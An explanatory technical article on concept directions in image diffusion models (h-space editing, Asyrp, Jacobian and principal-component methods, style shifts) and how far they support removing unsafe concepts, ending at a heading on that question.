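# Concept directions in image diffusion models and their use for removing concepts

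## What is a concept direction in a diffusion model?

An image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 or Google's Imagen, is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture through a series of small corrections, usually guided by a written prompt. Each intermediate result inside the network is a vector, or long list of numbers, and some visual concepts seem to correspond to particular directions in the space of those vectors. A concept direction is a vector that makes a concept (a smile, old age, a painter's style, nudity) more visible in the finished image when added to an intermediate result, and less visible when subtracted.

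*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) used such vectors to change the age, pose and expression of faces. Subtracting a concept's vector instead of adding it offers a way to keep that concept out of images. Steering means changing a model's internal representations during sampling without changing its weights. Concept erasure is a broader term for any change meant to stop a model from producing a concept while leaving its other abilities intact. Removal has to be more reliable than editing. A direction that adds a smile to most faces is useful, but people can still produce a removed concept by finding prompts on which the removal fails.

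### How noise becomes an image

Training starts from clean images. The training program mixes each image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, in a proportion that depends on the noise level $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 (a clean image) to nearly 0 (pure noise). The notation follows *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* by Song, Meng and Ermon (2020); many other papers write $\bar\alpha_t$ for the same quantity. The model's central network, the denoiser, takes $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$. Training lowers the squared error of that estimate.

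To make a new image, the sampler draws pure noise and removes it in rounds. One round is a sampling step, or timestep:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\underbrace{\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}}_{\text{predicted clean image}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}_{\text{term pointing back to } x_t} \;+\; \underbrace{\sigma_t z_t}_{\text{fresh noise}}$$

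For a single pixel with $x_t = 1$, $\alpha_t = 0.36$ and predicted noise of 0.8, the predicted clean value is $(1 - 0.8 \times 0.8)/0.6 = 0.6$. If the next level has $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.64$ and the sampler adds no fresh noise, the new value is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.96$. At each step, the sampler predicts the complete finished image and then adds back most of the predicted noise, so later steps can correct the prediction. An edit can change only the predicted clean image, or it can also change the noise added back. Haas and colleagues change both because this takes one pass through the network per step instead of two.

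When $\sigma_t = 0$, the starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the same starting noise always yields the same image. Researchers can then run the sampler twice from the same starting noise, with and without an edit, and attribute the difference to the edit.

The timing of an edit also matters. According to *SCALEX* (2025), which presents a method for exploring concepts inside diffusion models, early steps determine coarse attributes and late steps determine fine detail. A direction that works at one step may therefore do little at another. Ordinary sampling takes 50 to 250 guided evaluations of the network, according to Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, but extra training can reduce the number of steps to a handful or even one.

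Newer generators have a different training target. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) introduced Stable Diffusion 3, which mixes image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and trains its network to predict the velocity $u = \epsilon - x_0$. FLUX.1 does the same. Both quantities in the sampling equation can still be computed from the predicted velocity. The predicted clean image is $x_t - tu$ and the predicted noise is $x_t + (1-t)u$, so most of what follows about noise prediction also applies to these models.

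### How the prompt pulls on each step

A denoiser that merely receives the prompt tends to follow it loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the program blanks out the prompt at random, so one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt $c$ and without one. At each sampling step the network runs both ways, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

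$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

With $w = 0$ this is ordinary prompted sampling. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) uses the other common notation, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)]$, where $\varnothing$ is the blank prompt and $s = 1 + w$, so $s = 3$ and $w = 2$ are the same guidance strength. Stronger guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety. DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series adopted the method, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026).

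The bracketed difference closely resembles a concept direction, since it points from "any image" towards "an image that fits the prompt". But the sampler recomputes it at every step from the current noisy image, whereas a concept direction in the strict sense is a vector found once and then applied to many images. The word "linear" usually implies the substantial assumption that one fixed vector can replace a difference that changes with every image.

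### Where in the network a direction can sit

Stable Diffusion was developed from latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses the image into a grid of numbers. The Stable Diffusion autoencoder that Peebles and Xie used turns a 256 by 256 pixel colour image into a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each point. All the sampling takes place on this grid, and a decoder turns the final grid into pixels.

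A text encoder handles the prompt separately. It produces one vector per token (a word or a piece of one), and together these vectors form the prompt embedding. They enter the denoiser through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image features, while the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt embedding. At each position in the image, the model compares the query with every token's key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the tokens' values. A change to the prompt embedding therefore affects every part of the image whose queries match the changed tokens.

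The denoiser is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the image representation and its second half enlarges it, with cross-attention at several resolutions. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, the U-Net has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The smallest layer, in the middle, is the bottleneck, and researchers call the space of its activations h-space. In the face model that Haas and colleagues studied, a 256-by-256 colour image is 196,608 numbers at the input and 32,768 at the bottleneck, in an 8-by-8 grid with 512 channels.

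Skip connections copy features from the shrinking half of the U-Net straight to the enlarging half, so the output depends on the noisy image as well as on the bottleneck. Haas and colleagues observe that the bottleneck determines most, but not all, of a picture's high-level content. This is useful for editing, because changing a facial expression tends to leave the background intact. It could be a problem when removing a concept, because information missing from the bottleneck may still reach the output through the skip connections.

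Diffusion transformers, which Peebles and Xie introduced, have no narrow middle layer. They cut the compressed image into patches, treat each patch as a token, and pass the tokens through a stack of blocks of constant width. With two-by-two patches, a 32-by-32 grid becomes 256 tokens. Because the representation stays the same size throughout the stack, no layer is an obvious place to look for the image's meaning, and a method built for h-space has no corresponding layer to work on.

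Diffusion transformers also take in the prompt differently from U-Nets. Peebles and Xie's models took only class labels. Esser and colleagues extended the design to text by giving image and text tokens separate weights and joining the two sequences for attention, so that each influences the other. The text representation changes from layer to layer, partly in response to the image, whereas a U-Net uses the same prompt embedding at every layer. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image all build on diffusion transformers (*TIDE*, 2026), and *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) treats the multimodal version as the norm for modern generators.

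FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks, which keep text and image separate except during attention, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which process them together. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how the model's features act on one another, reports 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions at 512 by 512 pixels. The model also receives text as a pooled embedding, a single vector for the whole prompt. *SHIFT* (2026), which presents a steering method for FLUX.1, describes how the model combines this vector with the timestep and uses the result to adjust the computation inside the blocks. If an edit changes only the token vectors, the prompt can still influence the image through the pooled embedding.

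A concept direction can also be stored in a model's weights. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) stores one in a LoRA, a small trainable addition to a weight matrix, and varies the direction's strength by scaling that addition.

### Finding a direction and applying it

The simplest recipe is a difference of means. Collect activations from $n$ images that show the concept, $q_i^+$, and from $n$ that don't, $q_i^-$, and average the differences:

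$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(q_i^+ - q_i^-\right)$$

Haas and colleagues used a classifier to score generated faces for each attribute, then took the highest- and lowest-scoring faces as the two groups. Features that the groups share cancel in the average, but any other difference between them stays in the direction along with the intended attribute. For example, if most of the faces with glasses are old, the glasses direction will also add wrinkles.

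Given a direction, there are four things to do with it. Let $h$ be an activation, meaning the values at some layer for one position and one step, and let $v$ have length 1. The product $h \cdot v$ (multiply matching coordinates, then add up) measures how far $h$ extends along $v$. For $h = (3, 4, 1)$ and $v = (1, 0, 0)$ it is 3, and the operations give:

| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
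| Adding | $h + 2v$ | (5, 4, 1) |
| Subtracting a fixed amount | $h - 2v$ | (1, 4, 1) |
| Subtracting too much | $h - 5v$ | (−2, 4, 1) |
| Projecting out | $h - (h\cdot v)\,v$ | (0, 4, 1) |
| Reflecting | $h - 2(h\cdot v)\,v$ | (−3, 4, 1) |

A fixed subtraction removes the same amount regardless of how much of the concept is present. Subtracting $2v$ leaves some of the concept in this activation, while subtracting $5v$ produces negative values that may have been rare in training. Subtracting $2v$ also changes the activation of an image without the concept, from (0, 4, 1) to (−2, 4, 1).

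Projecting out removes exactly each activation's component along $v$, so it leaves (0, 4, 1) unchanged and has no strength to tune. It assumes that a component of zero means the concept is absent. If ordinary concept-free images average 1 along $v$, setting the component to 0 in every image also alters the images that never contained the concept.

Reflection reverses the sign of the component along the concept direction and preserves the vector's length, whereas projection shortens the vector (from about 5.1 to 4.1 in the example). When the concept is present, reflection moves the activation further from the concept than projection does. But if the component is already negative, reflection adds the concept it was supposed to suppress, as when (−3, 4, 1) becomes (3, 4, 1).

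When several vectors represent one concept, they span a concept subspace. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix $V$, then $h - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top h$ is $h$ with its component in that subspace removed. Haas and colleagues applied this formula to the directions themselves, for example to remove the age component from a glasses direction before using it.

In a real model, a full h-space code has a separate 8-by-8-by-512 block for every sampling step, or about 1.6 million numbers over 50 steps. Whoever steers the model has to choose whether to use one vector for all steps and positions or a separate vector for each.

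### Three things that "linear" can mean

Papers often justify these operations by the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses, and *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise finds separate interpretations in terms of subspaces, of probing and of intervention. For image models the most useful division is the one that Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) draw in *Do vision models know that three is three?*

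Separability means that a flat boundary (a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent) divides activations with the concept from activations without it. Directional linearity means that turning the concept on always moves the activation along the same vector $v$, though perhaps by different amounts. Additivity also requires the amount to be the same every time, so that concepts combine by addition.

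Separability is the easiest to show, but it doesn't imply directional linearity. Suppose two images without a concept sit at (−1, 0) and (−1, 10), and their counterparts with the concept sit at (1, 8) and (1, 2). The sign of the first coordinate separates the groups perfectly. Yet adding the concept moves the first image by (2, 8) and the second by (2, −8), which are nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.88). Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), to the first image gives (1, 0), which is on the correct side of the boundary but eight units from the image's actual counterpart at (1, 8). A classifier would label this point as having the concept, but the picture might show something else.

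Projecting out the first coordinate of the same four points leaves the images without the concept at 0 and 10, and the images with it at 8 and 2. Both groups average 5, so a linear fit to the remaining coordinate predicts the concept with no smaller squared error than a constant guess. This property is called linear guardedness. But the rule "between 1 and 9" still classifies all four images correctly, and a denoiser is a nonlinear network that could well have learned such a rule.

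Editing requires only approximate directional linearity. For example, a smile vector that points in roughly the right direction on most images will produce a visible smile. Combining several edits on one image, or using the same strength for every image, requires something close to additivity. A detector that decides when to intervene needs only separability.

Removal by projection also requires directional linearity, but it must hold exactly. If adding the concept moves every activation only along $v$, then projecting out $v$ maps the activations for an image with the concept and its counterpart without it to the same point, so no later layer can distinguish them. Any part of the change that is not along $v$ remains after projection. The condition must also hold for every form the concept can take, and at a place in the network that the information cannot bypass. Removal by subtracting a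 fixed amount of $v$ also requires that amount to be right each time.

Sonthalia and colleagues measured how far real networks fall short of this. They tested ten concepts, including the changes from two to three and from clean to dirty, in 46 vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors. For each concept, they sorted pictures into unrelated settings (such as handwritten digits, raised fingers and rendered spheres), estimated a direction in each setting from matched pairs, and checked whether other pairs differed in the same direction. The agreement beat chance in 99.1% of tests within a single setting but in only 52.2% across settings. Directions for age and object identity carried over almost everywhere, while the direction for the change from dry to wet carried over in 18.3% of tests.

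Movements can also align better than chance and still differ considerably. For the step from two to three in a CLIP encoder (a widely used model that matches images with captions), the cosines ran from 0.51 to 0.74 within a setting and from 0.08 to 0.29 across settings. Even a cosine of 0.74 leaves nearly half of a movement's squared length off the common direction. Some of that remainder is unrelated to number, because a handwritten 2 and its closest matching 3 also differ in stroke and slant. These networks analyse pictures rather than generate them, so the figures don't establish anything certain about a denoiser. They do suggest that a direction estimated from one kind of picture may cover a concept only in that kind of picture, which would be acceptable for editing but not for a safeguard.

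### How researchers measure success

Studies of concept removal report whether the concept still appears and how much the method damaged everything else, often using the same few tests and scores.

- I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) is a collection of prompts from real users that tend to produce sexual, violent or otherwise inappropriate images. It tests a safeguard under fairly ordinary use.
- Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are names of adversarial prompt sets, which test whether a safeguard holds against prompts built to defeat it.
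- Attack success rate is the share of test prompts for which the unwanted concept still appears in the image. Lower is better for the defender. An automatic classifier usually makes the call, so rates from studies with different classifiers are hard to compare.
- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. Peebles and Xie call it the standard metric and warn that small details of implementation shift it.
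- CLIP score rates how well an image matches a text, according to CLIP. After a removal, researchers want it to stay high on unrelated prompts.
- LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person, with 0 for identical images. Gandikota and colleagues used it together with CLIP score: their "rusty" slider raised the match with the intended text by 7.60 points, about the same as the 7.67 of an earlier editing method, at an LPIPS of 0.09 against 0.25, so it left far more of the original picture in place.

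## What shows that the U-Net bottleneck holds concept directions?

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked for a place inside a trained diffusion model where a small change would edit the picture predictably. Adjusting the starting noise until the image matched a text description distorted the picture or changed the wrong thing. Shifting the predicted noise at each sampling step had almost no effect. Working out why led them to the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp.

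### How Asyrp works

A sampling step uses the predicted noise twice: once to compute the predicted clean image, $P_t$, and once in the term pointing back to the noisy image, $D_t$. A shift $\Delta\epsilon$ in the predicted noise pushes these two terms in opposite directions, and the change that survives is

$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t-\beta_t}-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\;\Delta\epsilon$$

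where $\beta_t$ is the small amount of noise that separates one step from the next. With $\alpha_t = 0.36$ and $\beta_t = 0.001$, the factor is about −0.0006. If the shift enters only the predicted clean image, the factor is about −0.8, which is over a thousand times larger. Asyrp therefore runs the denoiser twice per step, with and without a shift $\Delta h_t$ added to the bottleneck activations, and uses the shifted prediction in the first term only:

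$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

The cancellation argument applies to a single step, but small remainders in the same direction add up across steps. If $\Delta\epsilon$ stays constant while $\alpha$ rises from 0.36 to 0.64, and we ignore the effect on later noise predictions, the total change is about $-0.47\,\Delta\epsilon$ whether the sampler takes one step or a hundred. This probably explains why Haas and colleagues obtained very similar edits without the asymmetry, just by rescaling the shift. Asyrp amplifies an edit but isn't required for bottleneck editing.

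To find a shift for a concept, Kwon and colleagues used CLIP. They took the difference $\Delta T$ between CLIP's vectors for two texts, such as "smiling face" and "face", and the difference $\Delta I$ between its vectors for the edited and original pictures. Training lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{direction}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}$$

which is zero when the picture has moved in the same direction as the text. A second term penalises differences between the edited and original pictures, so that the rest of the face stays as it was.

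Optimising a separate shift for every sampling step took many iterations and careful tuning. For almost all their results, Kwon and colleagues instead trained a small network, $f_t$, to compute the shift from the current bottleneck activations and the timestep. Training took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards, with 1,000 images. But $f_t$ can output a different shift for each image, so a successful edit doesn't show that one fixed vector would have worked.

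The edit applies only early in sampling, when the image's main content takes shape. With 1,000 timesteps counted down from the noisiest, the smile edit stops at 513, while the edit towards a Frida Kahlo self-portrait continues to 321 because a larger change needs more steps.

### The four properties and their tests

Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space has four properties. In contrast, they found that the same operations fail in the space of predicted noise.

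| Property | Claim | Test and result |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | The same shift has the same effect on different images | A smile shift optimised on one face made other faces smile. A shift in predicted noise, optimised the same way, distorted them. |
| Linearity | Scaling a shift scales the change, and shifts for several attributes combine | Larger multiples gave stronger smiles, and negative multiples, which training never used, reduced the smile. Shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" worked together. |
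| Robustness | Shifts don't degrade the image | Random shifts as large as the smile shift gave realistic images with small changes. Equivalent noise shifts caused severe distortion. |
| Consistency across timesteps | One shift can serve all the edited steps | Averaging the shifts over 20 images, and then over timesteps, gave almost the same edits. |

The last row is the best evidence for a fixed vector, because $f_t$ could produce a different shift for each image and averaging removes that variation. The linearity test is weaker evidence because it scaled the output of $f_t$. It shows that the strength of an edit can be adjusted by scaling each image's own shift, but not that all images share a shift.

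The main experiments used models that were each trained on one kind of picture (celebrity faces, dog faces, painted portraits, churches or bedrooms), and most of the property tests used faces. The results are mainly example images that the reader must judge by eye. In a survey, 80 participants compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole model for each edit. Overall, they preferred Asyrp in 95% of comparisons for ordinary face edits, 77% for churches, and 63% for edits that took faces outside the training data, such as "Neanderthal". These figures measure how good the edits look, and the edits came from $f_t$, so they are weak evidence of whether the space is linear.

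The properties also weaken in cases that matter for removal. As sampling proceeds, the shift for each step differs more from the average shift, and the averaged shifts caused small unintended changes when the edit left the training domain. On a model trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, Kwon and colleagues found that h-space didn't divide neatly by class. A whole orange, a pile of oranges, a cut orange and a single segment had different representations, so the researchers had to gather similar pictures before they could find a shift. Sonthalia and colleagues found something similar in vision encoders, where directions often held within one setting but not across settings.

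Kwon and colleagues found that the bottleneck, the eighth layer of the face model's U-Net, was a better choice than the other layers where they trained $f_t$. The first six layers produced hardly any visible change. The seventh and ninth produced the right edits but were hard to tune, and later layers left severe artefacts.

### Directions that nobody asked for

Asyrp starts with a concept and trains a shift to produce it, so the training itself might have created the direction. Haas and colleagues instead looked for directions that already stood out in the activations, then checked whether people could interpret them.

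Their first method was principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They generated random faces, saved the bottleneck activations, and ran the analysis separately at each timestep. Each editing direction combines the components of the same rank from all timesteps. Several leading components changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length made only minor changes, and at larger scales they degraded the image.

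Kwon and colleagues found that even random shifts three times as large gave varied and realistic pictures, which could suggest that almost any push in h-space produces a plausible new face. Haas and colleagues' results suggest that this robustness has limits, and that the clean, nameable edits belong to particular directions. But principal components are ranked by variance, so a concept that is rare, or that affects a small part of the picture, may never appear among the leading ones. The smile was the only localised change that Haas and colleagues saw.

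For smaller changes, they analysed one image at a time. Let $J_t$ be the Jacobian of the predicted noise with respect to the bottleneck activations, meaning the matrix that says how much each output number changes when each bottleneck number changes slightly:

$$J_t = \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, h_t)}{\partial h_t} = U_t\Sigma_t V_t^\top$$

The right-hand side is its singular value decomposition. The columns of $V_t$ with the largest singular values are the bottleneck directions that change the output most. They also change the predicted clean image most, because the formula for that image multiplies the predicted noise by a constant.

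For this face model, $J_t$ has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns, or about 6.4 billion entries per step. Haas and colleagues avoided computing it by using power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector $v$.
2. Compute $J_t v$ by measuring how fast the output changes as the activations move along $v$: $\;J_t v = \frac{\partial}{\partial a}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, h_t + a v)\big|_{a=0}$.
3. Treat that result as a constant and compute $J_t^\top J_t v = \frac{\partial}{\partial h_t}\,\langle \epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t),\, J_t v\rangle$.
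4. Rescale the result to length 1 and repeat from step 2.

Each round multiplies $v$'s component along each singular vector by the square of the corresponding singular value. If the two largest singular values are 2 and 1, the ratio of the first component to the second grows by a factor of 4 each round, and by a factor of 1,024 over five rounds. To find several directions at once, the algorithm makes the vectors perpendicular to each other again in each round.

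The resulting directions opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. When Haas and colleagues masked the output so that only one region counted, they found directions that changed that region. A direction found from one face, without text or labels, also had a similar effect on other faces, which supports homogeneity.

Neither method gave such readable directions on models trained on churches and bedrooms. Haas and colleagues attribute the success on faces to aligned training data. Alignment could matter a great deal because a bottleneck vector has separate values for each of the 64 positions in the 8-by-8 grid. A fixed vector can add a smile because the mouth is in the same position in every face picture, but the position of windows varies between pictures.

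Haas and colleagues also used a classifier to label faces, then computed directions as differences between the group means. A smile direction in h-space settled after a few labelled examples, while one computed from the starting noise needed more than 200 for a similar result. So a smile is much easier to find as a direction at the bottleneck than in the noise.

### When one direction carries several attributes

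The classifier directions often changed more than the intended attribute. To separate two attributes, Haas and colleagues projected one direction out of the other. They then edited 100 random faces, repeated this with ten seeds, and used CLIP to measure the change in five attributes. Three of the five edits came out as follows:

| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
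| Glasses, original | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, after projection | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Age, original | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Age, after projection | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Hat, original | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Hat, after projection | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

Each column uses its own pair of text prompts, so it is safer to compare values within a column than across a row. The hat direction improved a lot. The glasses direction lost most of its effect on age and gender, but its effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. The age direction kept nearly all of its effect on glasses.

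Projection makes two vectors perpendicular in h-space, but their effects in the picture can still overlap because the later layers of the U-Net are nonlinear and each vector is only an estimate of its concept. These side effects are an inconvenience in editing, but a more serious problem in concept removal, where a direction perpendicular to the estimated vector can still produce some of the concept.

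### Each image has its own set of directions

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, asked how far the useful directions differ between images. They measured a small change $v$ in the noisy image by the size of the response it causes at the bottleneck:

$$\|v\|_{\text{pb}}^2 = v^\top J_x^\top J_x\, v, \qquad J_x = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

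This is called a pullback metric because it carries the ordinary measure of distance in h-space back to the space of noisy images. The Jacobian here covers the first half of the U-Net, from noisy image to bottleneck, while Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian from bottleneck to output.

Each pair of singular vectors of $J_x$ consists of a change to the noisy image, $v_i$, and the direction in which the bottleneck responds, $u_i$. Park and colleagues kept the top 50 pairs and called the space spanned by the $u_i$ the local tangent space. They could edit a picture by moving the noisy image along one $v_i$ at a single sampling step. Edits at early steps changed age or species, and edits at later steps changed details such as nose colour and facial expression.

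To reuse a direction on a second image, they projected $u_i$ onto the second image's tangent space and converted the result back into a change to the noisy image. This worked at the first sampling step but gave unsatisfactory edits after 40% of the noise schedule had passed, by which time the tangent spaces had become less similar.

Park and colleagues measured the distance between two tangent spaces as $\sqrt{\sum_k\theta_k^2}$, where $\theta_k$ are the principal angles between them. Averaged over pairs of 15 samples, this distance was smallest at the first step and grew during sampling. They conclude that a generally applicable direction becomes harder to find in later steps. They also found that tangent spaces at different timesteps were more alike in a model trained on celebrity faces than in one trained on ImageNet. This suggests that reusing one vector at every step is safer on simple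 data.

This doesn't rule out a global direction for a particular concept. The measure compares whole 50-dimensional spaces, which can share one direction and differ in the rest. For example, two planes in three-dimensional space that meet at a right angle have a distance of $\pi/2$, the largest possible, yet both contain the line where they meet. A smile direction could be shared in the same way. Park and colleagues also took the straight-line geometry of h-space from earlier work by Kwon and colleagues, so their results aren't independent evidence that the space is flat.

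In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that averaging local directions to get global ones, a method some of them had used earlier, fails for many interesting attributes. They instead trained a set of numbered shifts together with a second network, which takes the original and shifted images and predicts which shift was used and how strongly. Shifts that are easy to tell apart tend to correspond to distinct attributes. At first, on handwritten digits, the shifts were easy to tell apart only because they turned every image into a fixed, meaningless pattern, so they added a third network to penalise unrealistic results.

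They call the resulting directions global, but a small network computes each shift from the current activations, as in Asyrp. So all the images share a rule for producing shifts, but not necessarily a single vector.

### What the bottleneck leaves out

Haas and colleagues also tested directly what the bottleneck controls. They generated two faces, then regenerated them from the same noise with their bottleneck activations swapped. High-level features such as gender moved to the other picture, while the backgrounds did not.

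This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes the activations and observes the result. It shows that the bottleneck determines much of how the person in the picture looks. But it swaps the entire code for all timesteps, not one component, so it shows where the information is without showing that it is arranged in directions. The published demonstration also uses only one pair of faces.

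The unchanged backgrounds are evidence that the rest of the picture's content bypasses the bottleneck, presumably through the skip connections. Consistent with this, Kwon and colleagues reported that Asyrp edits the main object but seldom changes the overall style or peripheral objects. Other layers hold recognisable concepts too. *Revelio* (2025), a study of what diffusion models encode at different depths, found that layers vary in the visual detail they capture, from local colour and texture to animal breeds, camera angles and poses. Editing the bottleneck therefore may not fully remove a texture or an object that can appear anywhere in the picture. Only tests of safety vectors can show whether enough of an unsafe concept passes through the bottleneck for it to be removed there.

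Skip connections cause a second problem, even when the direction is right. Adding $\lambda\,\Delta h$ to an activation changes its length:

$$\|h + \lambda\,\Delta h\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\lambda\,\langle h, \Delta h\rangle + \lambda^2\|\Delta h\|^2$$

A perpendicular shift lengthens the bottleneck activation $h$. For example, a shift of length 5 stretches an $h$ of length 10 to about 11.2. *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Jeong, Kwon and Uh, which found that the lengths of the bottleneck and skip features are correlated and that disturbing this relationship produces visible artefacts. Projecting a component out of $h$ shortens it, so a removal method that does this could also produce artefacts.

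Sun and colleagues instead rotate the activation, which preserves its length, and compute a new direction for each image and timestep. Their method achieved a lower (better) FID than Asyrp on faces (26.8 against 53.9), animal faces (13.7 against 20.9) and cars (18.9 against 28.5). It also differs from Asyrp in where its directions come from and how it prevents errors from accumulating, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rotation alone. Still, the best results here come from a method that uses neither a fixed vector nor a straight path.

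### Does it carry over to Stable Diffusion?

Kwon and colleagues left Stable Diffusion to later research, noting that the bottleneck of a latent diffusion model might have a different meaning. Park and colleagues tried their local directions on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Some edits worked, but others caused abrupt changes. Edits at the first sampling step, which gave the best results with their face models, often changed Stable Diffusion images in drastic and unexpected ways, except in landscapes with no main object.

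The prompt also changes the local directions. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions made the picture more like a lion. Park and colleagues compared 50 captions and found that similar prompts gave similar tangent spaces, and that the prompt's influence weakened later in sampling. So in a text-to-image model, a direction estimated under one prompt may not be right under another.

In *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) recorded the bottleneck activations of a text-to-image latent diffusion model for many prompts. They found the raw activations noisy and inconsistent across timesteps, so they used an adapter that lets the model generate an image in a few steps and kept only the activations from the first step. The inconsistency they found in raw activations qualifies Kwon and colleagues' report that trained shifts were consistent.

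With that set-up, the activations reflected what the model would draw. Zeng and colleagues compared descriptions of people in ten professions with and without words for gender. For pilots, the female version was 0.047 farther from the neutral one in cosine distance than the male version was, and only 1.7% of the images from neutral prompts showed women. For teachers, the difference was almost zero and 58% of the images showed women. Professions between these two followed the pattern less closely. Doctors, for example, had a larger difference than chefs (0.017 against 0.014) but also more women (45% against 12%).

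They also grouped the activations for 24,700 food captions into clusters and added a cluster's average to the activations for "a photo of food". Adding the average for square dishes produced a square plate, adding the one for pots produced a pot, and adding both produced a square pot, as we would expect if the directions are additive. But the evidence is a handful of pictures from one random seed, and the vectors are averages of whole activations, which contain much more than the shape of a dish.

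An artist's style is a harder test, since Asyrp seldom changed a picture's overall style. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first plotted the bottleneck activations of 500 paintings each by Van Gogh and Monet using t-SNE, which places similar high-dimensional vectors close together on a flat map. The two painters formed separate clusters at all four noise levels. This shows at most that the styles are separable, because t-SNE doesn't preserve directions.

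Next, Lee and colleagues trained a small network for each artist, on 500 to 1,800 of the artist's paintings, to output a style shift from the current activations. Every painting had the caption "A painting", so the caption gave no information about the artist. They trained the network to reduce the noise-prediction error on that artist's work, with no CLIP loss. Adding the shift at a strength of 1 to 1.5 turned photographs into pictures in the artist's style. The method also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the larger SDXL after they trained new networks for those models.

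They describe the result as more faithful to the style, but their measurements don't support this. For Van Gogh, the method had an FID of 9.5, better than the 12.0 of a plain "Van Gogh style" prompt but worse than the 7.7 of Textual Inversion, which learns a new word vector for the style. Textual Inversion also had the better FID for the other two artists compared, Chagall and Renoir. The bottleneck method produced more varied images. Its Van Gogh images scored 0.297 for diversity, against 0.220 for Textual Inversion and 0.335 for the real paintings.

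Lee and colleagues report a failure that bears more directly on removal. Nicholas Roerich painted mostly mountains, and when they applied his style to a photograph of trees and fields, mountain-like shapes appeared in the result. The network had learned Roerich's subjects along with his style, just as a glasses direction can also encode age. Lee and colleagues only add styles, so it remains untested whether subtracting Roerich's shift would remove his brushwork, his mountains or both.

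## Can a bottleneck direction keep out unsafe content?

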